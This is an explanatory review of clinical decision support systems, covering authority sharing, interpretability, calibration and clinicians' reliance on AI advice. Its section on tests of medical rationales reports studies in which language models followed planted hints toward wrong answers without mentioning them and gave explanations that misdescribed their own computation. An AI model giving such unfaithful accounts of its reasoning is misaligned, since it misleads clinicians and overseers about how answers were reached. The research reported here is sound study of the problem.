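# Authority Sharing and Auditability in Human–AI Clinical Decision Support

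## Clinical decision support and the people around it

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice during care. It might warn a physician that two drugs interact, estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight, or propose diagnoses that fit a set of symptoms. Researchers built the first computerised ones in the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes these early systems as time-consuming, poorly integrated with other hospital software, and little used outside academic projects. Most systems now run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the database where a hospital keeps patient information, or inside the order-entry screens clinicians use to prescribe drugs and request tests.

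Traditional clinical decision support software matches facts about one patient against a store of medical knowledge and shows the clinician the result. Some newer systems also prepare an order or carry one out. Doubts about who would be at fault when a clinician followed poorly explained advice date back to the first systems, according to Sutton and colleagues. These doubts arguably mattered less when a person had to take every further step by hand.

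### Rules, predictors and language models

The oldest systems run on rules that people write by hand, in the form IF this is true of the patient, THEN show that message. The standard example is a drug-interaction alert. If a physician orders the antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole for a patient taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, the software warns of bleeding because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) counts such systems among the most mature and widely adopted uses of AI in clinical work. They still make up the majority in antibiotic prescribing, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 review. Anyone with access to a rule can read it and see why the alert fired. But a rule covers only the circumstances its writers thought of,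 and it tends to miss decisions that depend on context.

Developers build statistical and machine-learned predictors by fitting a model to the records of past patients. The model then turns a new patient's measurements into a risk score or a category. Hospitals use such models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software computes a score from vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts the ward when the score passes a threshold. Because the model learns from data how much each measurement should count, its logic is often much harder to follow than a written rule. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating these systems, treats this change as a shift in the relation between clinician and software. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such systems had not reached widespread use, but surveys of American hospitals have since shown that this is out of date.

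Language-model assistants are the newest of these tools. A language model generates text in reply to text, so it can work with the free-form notes that rules and most predictors handle badly. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) describes how an assistant given a patient's record can summarise years of notes, point out missing or conflicting information and suggest possible diagnoses. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same input can produce different outputs and that the phrasing of the request can change the result. This matters a good deal for later checking, because a reviewer who repeats a question may get a different answer.

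A language model becomes an agent when it is given tools and allowed to choose its next step. McKinney and colleagues define an agent as a system that plans and executes a sequence of actions on its own. A simple clinical example is an agent that reads a case description, picks the right risk calculator, runs it and reports the score. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, cites a test of this arrangement by Goodell and colleagues. Access to purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents that used GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents that used LLaMA models. Here the language model selects the tool and a fixed formula does the arithmetic, so a single product can combine several of the techniques above. A hospital that wants to know how its software reached an answer may therefore have to examine each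 part separately.

Vendors and researchers use the word "agent" loosely. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports for whether each system took more than one action towards a goal, whether it changed course in response to what it found, and whether it used outside tools, altered its environment or handed work on as the situation required. The system clearly met all three conditions in only 13 reports, and only two of those evaluated a live workflow between nurses and software.

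### From patient data to recorded action

Suppose the patient on warfarin comes to hospital with a urinary infection, and the physician starts to order trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole. The resulting recommendation passes through six stages.

1. The software gathers data: the new order, the patient's list of current drugs, perhaps a recent clotting test.
2. It computes an output. Here a rule matches the pair of drugs and returns a warning about bleeding. A predictor would return a probability at this point, and a language model a paragraph of text.
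3. The screen displays the output, either as a quiet note beside the order or as a box that the physician must deal with before going on.
4. The physician authorises or rejects. She may cancel the order and choose another antibiotic. She may also override the warning, keep the drug and plan an extra clotting test.
5. Staff execute the action. The pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it, in some hospitals after scanning barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband.
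6. The software records the alert, the physician's response and what the patient in the end received.

Failures occur at every one of these points, and some leave little trace. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded clinicians to vaccinate patients without a spleen, who are more prone to serious infection. The reminder depended on the patient's formal problem list. For 71% of the patients whose records mentioned a splenectomy, the problem list did not, so the system issued no reminder, and a log of alerts and responses would not have exposed the fault.

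Hospitals' systems vary widely in which drug interactions they flag and how forcefully they present the warnings. Clinicians who face too many trivial warnings start to dismiss the important ones too. A hospital that reviews an override therefore needs to know what the screen showed as well as what the physician clicked.

Decision authority, the recognised right to settle what is done for a patient, is visible mainly in how a displayed recommendation comes to be carried out. In the warfarin case, a person must authorise the action first. A hospital can remove that step for some actions and let the software proceed within stated limits, which is delegation. Sutton and colleagues give an early example from Heidelberg, where the hospital routinely switched newly admitted patients to equivalent drugs from its own list and found that one in five substitutions was wrong. It built an algorithm for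 the task that could handle 91.6% of 202 medication consultations automatically, without an error. That is about 185 switches, too few to rule out a true error rate of one per cent. Under such an arrangement, the decision about the individual drug is largely made by the people who wrote the algorithm and chose which cases it may settle. Many intermediate arrangements lie between full authorisation and full delegation, and engineers rank them as levels of automation.

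Auditability, a reviewer's ability to reconstruct and test a decision afterwards, depends on the recording stage, where the software must store information from all the earlier stages. If the warfarin patient's decision record contains only "alert overridden", a reviewer cannot tell whether the drug list was up to date, which version of the rule was running, or whether the physician saw the warning as a box or as a small grey note.

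### Who takes part, and who answers for what

Physicians are the most visible users of clinical decision support, but nurses and pharmacists also receive its recommendations and carry out much of the resulting care. Patients are affected by the outcome and may refuse the treatment.

The hospital chooses the software, sets alert thresholds and is supposed to check that the software works. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports who had the job of checking at hospitals that used predictive models. Two-thirds of these hospitals named a special committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and 74% named more than one body. About 82% evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% evaluated all or most of them. After installation, 79% followed up on at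 least some models and 58% on all or most. The hospitals reported this information themselves, and a committee that existed only on paper would count.

Developers build and update the software. They are often the companies that sell the EHR, which supplied predictive models to 80% of the hospitals using them in 2024. Half of those hospitals also used models they had developed themselves, so the developer and the hospital can be the same organisation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some of this software as medical devices. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded decision support from FDA regulation if it meets certain criteria, among them that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

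With so many parties involved, it helps to distinguish authority, responsibility and accountability, as hospitals had to do long before they used AI. For example, a nurse may ask a nursing assistant to measure a diabetic patient's blood glucose before lunch. The physician prescribed the insulin and has the authority to change the prescription; delegating the measurement gives neither the nurse nor the assistant that authority. The assistant has responsibility for the measurement, meaning the duty to do it properly. The nurse remains accountable for the patient's overall nursing care under the *Delegation Guidelines* from NCSBN, the American body of state nursing boards. ANA and NCSBN's *Joint Statement on Delegation* defines accountability as being answerable for one's own choices, decisions and actions against a standard. If the assistant misreads the meter, the mistake is the assistant's,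 but the nurse may still have to explain why she gave the task to that person and how she supervised it.

Clinicians can be responsible for patients without having the authority to make decisions about their care, as some nurses described in *Newly Graduated Nurses' Experiences Regarding Job Readiness*, a 2025 interview study. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a newborn went home although nurses and physicians thought the discharge unsafe. Every nurse declined to sign, and the nurse manager completed the paperwork. The story comes from an online forum, where people who replied disputed parts of it, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

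Software can take over the assistant's part in the glucose example, and increasingly some of the nurse's. Nursing rules do not easily cover this. NCSBN bars nurses from delegating nursing judgement, and El Arab and colleagues use "AI-enabled task allocation" instead of "delegation" because "delegation" has a professional meaning. Permitting a program to act within limits transfers only a task. The program cannot appear before a licensing board or explain itself to a family, so a person or an organisation has to. In practice, it is often unclear which one, and El Arab and colleagues found no study that tested accountability or redress after an error involving AI.

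### How widely hospitals and physicians use these systems

The best recent figures come from the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 survey and weighted them to represent the country. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Counts of authorised devices come from the FDA's public list, which the agency updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The new total comes from a secondary source, The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

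| What the source counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using any AI, 2025 | 81% | Richwine and colleagues |
| Hospitals using AI to predict inpatients' risks or course, 2025 | 70% | Richwine and colleagues |
| Hospitals using AI for clinical decision support, 2025 | 54% | Richwine and colleagues |
| Hospitals using AI to recommend treatments, 2025 | 41% | Richwine and colleagues |
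| Physicians using at least one AI application in practice, 2026 | 72% | AMA |
| Physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care, 2026 | 39% | AMA |
| Physicians using AI to assist diagnosis, 2026 | 17% | AMA |
| AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation, September 2026 | 1,614 | The Medical Futurist |

The headline figure of 81% for hospitals includes much that is not decision support. The most common single use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The 81% in the AMA's physician survey measures something different. The AMA added the 72% of doctors who used at least one AI tool to the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

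Growth in hospitals' use of AI is hard to judge because the published figures don't all count the same things. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI, which includes language models, in 2024. Richwine and colleagues report 77% for 2025, but that figure includes tools that run outside the EHR. Their figure of 61% for tools inside the EHR seems more comparable, and is still roughly double the 2024 figure. Use of predictive models appears to fall, from the 71% that Chang and colleagues give for EHR-integrated models in 2024 to 57% in 2025. This is probably partly because the earlier analysis left out hospitals that answered "don't know" and the later one counted them as non-users. Adoption also varies by type of hospital. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged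 to a larger system used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones.

The FDA total counts products that may be sold as devices. It does not show how many hospitals use them, is weighted heavily towards radiology, and excludes the decision support that Congress exempted. It also appears to include no generative AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that the agency did not appear to have authorised a generative device, The Medical Futurist found none on the September list, and in August the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. Most American hospitals now use language-model tools, and they seem to have adopted them without FDA review, in many cases because writing notes and similar office work fall outside the definition of a device.

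For the patient on warfarin, the practical questions are what the physician sees on the screen and whether she understands it, who has the right to decide about the antibiotic, and what someone else could check a month later if the patient bled. When one of the answers is poor, hospital staff can usually consult a pharmacist down the corridor or phone a second physician, which a spacecraft crew far from Earth could not do.

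## What makes a recommendation interpretable

The physician in the warfarin case must decide whether to believe a warning about bleeding. How well she can do that depends on the warning's interpretability, which is how well a user can understand what a recommendation says and what it is based on. Writers on medical AI use the word in different ways. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* uses "interpretability" for the clarity of a model's inner workings and "explainability" for explanations that physicians can understand, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the two words interchangeably.

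Suppose a ward's software predicts sepsis and displays "risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours: 30%". A nurse can understand this output without knowing how the software computed it. If the software adds up points from a published table, she can also read the model and redo the sum. She can't do this with a neural network, which has far too many internal numbers for anyone to follow. The vendor may then supply a bar chart, generated afterwards by a separate program, that explains the prediction by naming heart rate and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) as the main contributors. The nurse can also confirm in the laboratory results that the lactate is high and examine the patient, which gives her evidence she can check independently of the software's reasoning.

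A product can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. The 30% figure, for example, is clear even if the model behind it is useless. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) argues that what counts as an explanation also depends on the user's goals and existing knowledge. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* proposes that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it. Most current explanations don't reliably enable them to do this.

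### Scoring rules and other readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes interpretable models as ones that developers have constrained in form so that people can use them. A scoring rule, for example, gives points for a few findings, such as two for a high lactate and one for a fast heart rate, and a table converts the total into a risk. Experts can choose the points, or an algorithm can fit them to patient records under restrictions such as a maximum of five items and whole-number points. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules are also interpretable. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so a tree with 400 branches is too large to follow in practice.

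Readable models have common faults that a reader can at least find by looking. A cut-off at 110 beats per minute treats heart rates of 109 and 111 as different but 111 and 160 as the same. Point values that developers fitted to one hospital's patients may not suit another's. The inputs can also be wrong, as when the vaccination reminder relied on incomplete problem lists.

### Explanations added afterwards

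Feature attributions divide a prediction among the patient's measurements. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes the popular SHAP method as giving each measurement a share of the gap between this patient's prediction and the average one. Suppose the average predicted risk on the ward is 8%, and a patient's lactate and heart rate together raise the prediction to 30%. The lactate alone would raise it to 18%, and the heart rate alone to 14%. The lactate therefore adds 10 points if the software counts it first and 16 if it counts it second, an average of 13. The heart rate adds 6 or 12, an average of 9. The two shares sum to the 22-point gap. With more measurements, the software averages over many more orderings. LIME, another common method, alters the case slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula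 to the results.

These numbers look more definite than they are. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution methods can give different explanations for the same prediction. *To explain or not to explain?* emphasises the risk that clinicians may mistake an association for a cause. If physicians order blood cultures mainly when they already suspect infection, the order can raise a sepsis score. An attribution chart would show this correctly, but a reader could easily misunderstand it.

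Image heat maps colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Many are made by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A bright patch over the lower left lung doesn't show whether the network responded to a shadow, a rib or a tube. In Rudin's example, the heat map supporting the label "Siberian husky" for a photograph of a dog looks almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Hatherley and colleagues defend such methods but acknowledge an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues that produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that these methods are often unstable and that few have had adequate clinical validation.

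Some systems show similar past cases. The software turns each patient's record or scan into a list of numbers and retrieves the earlier patients whose lists are closest. The advantage is that a physician can read those cases and judge the resemblance herself. But closeness in the model's numbers may reflect the type of scanner more than the disease, and the retrieved patients' outcomes depend partly on how their doctors treated them. The cases help explain the output if the model reaches its answer by comparing them, but they may have had nothing to do with the answer if a separate program looks them up later.

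A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output, such as "with a lactate of 1.8 instead of 4.1, the alert would not have fired". The software searches for a small change to the inputs that has this effect. It can usually find several such changes, but some are impossible, such as making the patient twenty years younger. More dangerously, a clinician may read the explanation as advice. Paracetamol may lower the sepsis score by lowering the patient's temperature, but it doesn't treat the infection.

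### Cited sources and written rationales

Language-model assistants often attach references to guidelines or papers. Typically the software searches a collection of documents, adds the best matches to the model's input, and asks for an answer with citations. A clinician can open a cited guideline and check it, so citations can provide independent evidence. They fail when the source does not exist, is out of date, or does not support the sentence it is cited for. Even correct citations don't establish how the patient's own findings affected a diagnosis, as Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. Their system, Decision2Care, instead lets a reviewer remove a finding and re-run the case.

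A written rationale looks like the most natural form of explanation. Developers ask a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The steps read like a colleague's reasoning, and many researchers treat them as the model's actual reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. Of the 35 medical papers in that set, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model worked.

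An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation would have convinced most readers, but it was not faithful to the model's actual calculation.

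For a model's stated reasoning to be faithful, Barez and colleagues argue, the answer must depend on the stated steps, and those steps must include every critical cause of the answer. They need not be a full transcript of the computation. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound logic, but concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

### Tests of medical rationales

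Readers can't tell from a rationale alone whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, because a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why. To test faithfulness, researchers have to alter something and see whether the answer changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers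 wrong, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was made up after the answer was chosen. That comparison is shaky because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly when text was missing.

Their test with hints is stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. When the researchers added a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A referral letter that says "probably pneumonia" might well have a similar effect. If the software takes its diagnosis from the letter but cites only the fever and the cough, the physician will think she has two independent opinions when she has one. Barez and colleagues mention the objection that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they still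 consider any notable amount dangerous.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had each list the clinical concepts behind its answer. Deleting a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla et al. suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterward.

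A more benign explanation is that exam questions contain redundant evidence. A good physician who cites fever, cough and crackles in the chest would still diagnose pneumonia if someone deleted the fever. Wrong answers may simply be easier to change. When Bolla and colleagues merely reworded the questions, the answer also changed in 10% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. The average across the six models was about 22%, nearly the same as when they deleted a concept. Some of the concepts that appeared to drive an answer may therefore have had no effect on it.

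The most thorough audit is *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), which covers 14 models and about 364,000 generated answers. The researchers changed clinical details in exam questions, for instance from "acute" to "chronic" mountain sickness. After that change, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute condition and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the rationale nor the answer reflected the changed detail in 72.9% of cases.

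The unchanged answers were usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and agreed in 98.5% of cases that the original answer remained defensible or that the question was ambiguous. Because a model might also have taken the new detail into account without mentioning it, Xu and colleagues ran two further tests. They deleted or altered parts of the written reasoning and had each model continue from there, which left accuracy almost unchanged in most models. They also compared answers with and without written reasoning in nine models and found that the reasoning typically brought no improvement.

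Xu and colleagues call the rationales "decorative" because they do not drive the final answer. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which would mean misdescribing what did drive the answer, and they allow that a decorative rationale may still help a reader check the answer. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. All three studies used multiple-choice questions instead of patients' notes, and many of the models were small or have since been superseded. On present evidence, a clinician can use a rationale as a list of claims to check against the chart, but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the software reached its answer.

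### The dispute over readable models

Rudin thinks that medicine and other high-stakes fields should mostly use readable models instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. Her main argument is that these explanations can't be completely faithful to the original model. If one were, it would be the original model, and the unreadable version would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and may even predict the model's outputs well while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict re-arrest. ProPublica journalists built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

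She also denies that readability generally reduces accuracy. She finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, while readable results exposed errors in the data and led to larger improvements. A readable model also lets users see what it leaves out, so a physician who knows that a score ignores yesterday's surgery can allow for the surgery herself.

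Hatherley and colleagues answer the argument about faithfulness by pointing out that scientific models and idealisations help people understand things despite being literally false. They cite an experiment in which added explanations made users better at predicting how changes to a model's inputs would affect its output. Barez and colleagues' definition also weakens Rudin's argument, since an explanation that covers only the important causes can be incomplete without being unfaithful. But this shows only that a faithful explanation is possible, so a hospital would still have to test whether the ones on its screens are faithful.

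Cabour and colleagues say that complex models have been more accurate than readable ones in fields that include health. In a 2021 article quoted by the trade publication HealthExec, Babic and colleagues, who are critics of added explanations, argue that clear procedures may justify losing some accuracy in certain settings. Rudin's position is strongest for risk scores that use laboratory values and vital signs, where a hospital can build both types of model and compare them. It is harder to apply to scans, although she believes that developers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy. An assistant that summarises years of free-text notes has no obvious readable substitute.

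*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) doubts that current explainability methods can support decisions about individual patients. An explanation may show how a model reached its output, but it doesn't show that the output is correct. For example, a heat map can highlight the correct part of the lung even when the diagnosis is wrong. The paper therefore advises against requiring explainability for clinical use and calls instead for rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere.

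Hatherley and colleagues accept that an added explanation cannot justify an output by itself. They think it can help justify one when the clinician also knows how well the system performs, which data its developers used and where it tends to fail. They also cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. Their most general reply is that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and medicine relies on those experts anyway. This comparison is limited because a physician can question a colleague who gives a bad reason, and the colleague has to answer for it.

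Validation has a similar limitation. A model that is right for 95% of patients in a good study may still be wrong about a particular patient, and the study cannot show in advance which patients it will get wrong. Developers try to reduce this problem by attaching a measure of uncertainty to each output.

### Calibration and prediction sets

Software is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If sepsis software is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% risk will develop sepsis. A hospital can check this without understanding the model, by grouping past predictions into risk bands and counting how many patients in each band developed sepsis. Calibration alone doesn't make software useful. If 8% of the ward's patients develop sepsis, software that displays 8% for everyone is calibrated but can't help clinicians tell which patients are at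 higher risk. Software that is well calibrated at one hospital may also be poorly calibrated at another where the disease is rarer. If a language model writes "I am 90% certain", someone still has to compare such statements with outcomes to find out whether they are calibrated.

A prediction set lists several possible diagnoses instead of one, and the list is long enough to contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90% and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records the developers did not use to build the model. For each of these calibration cases, the software computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The software sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Say this score is 0.85.

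For a new patient, the software includes every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) a probability of 0.45, pneumonia 0.30, heart attack 0.17 and everything else combined 0.08, the set contains the first three.

The 90% comes from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when the software sorts all the scores together. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will tend to produce larger sets.

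The guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each one. Suppose that four-fifths of patients have typical symptoms and their sets contain the correct answer 95% of the time, while the remaining fifth are frail with vague symptoms and their sets contain it only 70% of the time. The overall rate is still 90%, so a physician who relies on that figure for a frail patient will be too confident. The rate also depends on which cases are used for calibration. With only 99 cases, a hospital's actual rate will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of patients changes, for instance during an influenza season.

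The method also counts all misses equally. In the example, the set leaves out "everything else", which might include a tear in the aorta that can kill within hours. A hospital can calculate separate cut-offs for frail patients or for each diagnosis, but each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own, and the rare diagnoses that physicians most fear missing have few.

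## Whether explanations help clinicians know when to trust advice

Even well-calibrated software is sometimes wrong, so physicians have to decide whether to accept its advice for each patient. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians expect explanations to help with this. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinical professionals called explanations essential for trust, particularly when they disagreed with the software. So far, experiments have provided little evidence that explanations help clinicians rely on advice appropriately.

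### Four outcomes of advice

The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented numbers for 100 patients. The software is right about 80 of them. Some clinicians see only its advice, and others see an explanation too.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 patients) | Appropriate reliance: 60 without explanation, 72 with | Under-reliance: 20 without, 8 with |
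| Advice is wrong (20 patients) | Over-reliance: 8 without, 14 with | Appropriate rejection: 12 without, 6 with |

Suppose, for simplicity, that a clinician who rejects wrong advice always finds the right diagnosis. Accuracy then rises from 72 patients (60 + 12) to 78 (72 + 6), so the explanation would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But clinicians now accept wrong advice for 14 patients instead of 8. The explanation has made them more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, which raises accuracy only because the advice is right often enough. If they accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates from software that was right for only 60 patients, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 69 to 66.

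*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title. A study can't detect false reliance if all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases with correct advice, which it lists as a limitation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. Over-reliance alone doesn't prove automation bias, because a clinician might have made the same mistake unaided, so researchers need to know what clinicians decide without the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation and cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of it in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions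 that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience evidently helped, but not nearly enough. These percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made almost a third of the later ones wrong.

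### Experiments with biased and unsafe advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model, one that makes the same mistake about a whole group of patients. Clinicians read written cases and estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases unaided, then six more in randomly assigned conditions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, their accuracy rose from 73% unaided to 75.9% with a standard model's predictions and 77.4% with both predictions and explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that biased predictions lowered accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased by patient demographics.

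Part of the reason may be that a heat map can look right when the diagnosis is wrong, as Ghassemi and colleagues warned. Written explanations have a similar problem. *AI Consilium* cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when the software added a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so a second look at the scan may account for some of the improvement.

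These studies measured diagnostic judgements. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied prescribing, which is closer to an action than diagnosis is. Intensive-care researchers have since studied prescribing in physical simulations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes one with six simulated sepsis patients. The physician examines a mannequin and the patient's data, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse asks how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed first and then saw the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

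Physicians with the same information chose widely different initial doses. This makes the two-by-two table harder to apply, because nobody can simply mark advice right or wrong when competent physicians disagree about the dose. The eye-tracking researchers instead rated recommendations as safe or unsafe, and piloted the cases on other doctors, whose views matched 93% of the ratings. The intensive-care study found no statistically significant correlation between how unusual a physician's initial dose was and how well that physician stopped unsafe advice.

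### Trials with language models

A language model can phrase a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial of a related question: whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its incorrect advice.

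*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

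The trial shows that even trained physicians score lower with erroneous advice than with correct advice. It is less clear how much of the gap is automation bias. Some physicians presumably adopted the errors, but others may have spotted them and still scored lower because the control group had correct advice in the same three cases. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. Errors also appeared in half of the cases, which is far more than a hospital should tolerate.

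Wrong advice was much rarer in a randomised crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all observations, a rate that is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. This kind of harm is possible only when the prediction is wrong, so the more relevant figure is 12 out of 120, or 10%.

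In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians using a language model that reasoned without outside tools trusted an incorrect output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. Such trust errors were significantly less common with an agent that used tools. Physicians rejected the agent's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented material, and in 49 of these they did not rank its final output first.

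This is some of the better evidence that visible reasoning influences reliance, but it doesn't show that the influence is always good. A written rationale may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so a physician who rejects an answer for its bad reasoning may sometimes reject a correct one. The two systems also differed in more than what they displayed, and physicians said whether they would rely on an output but didn't have to treat patients.

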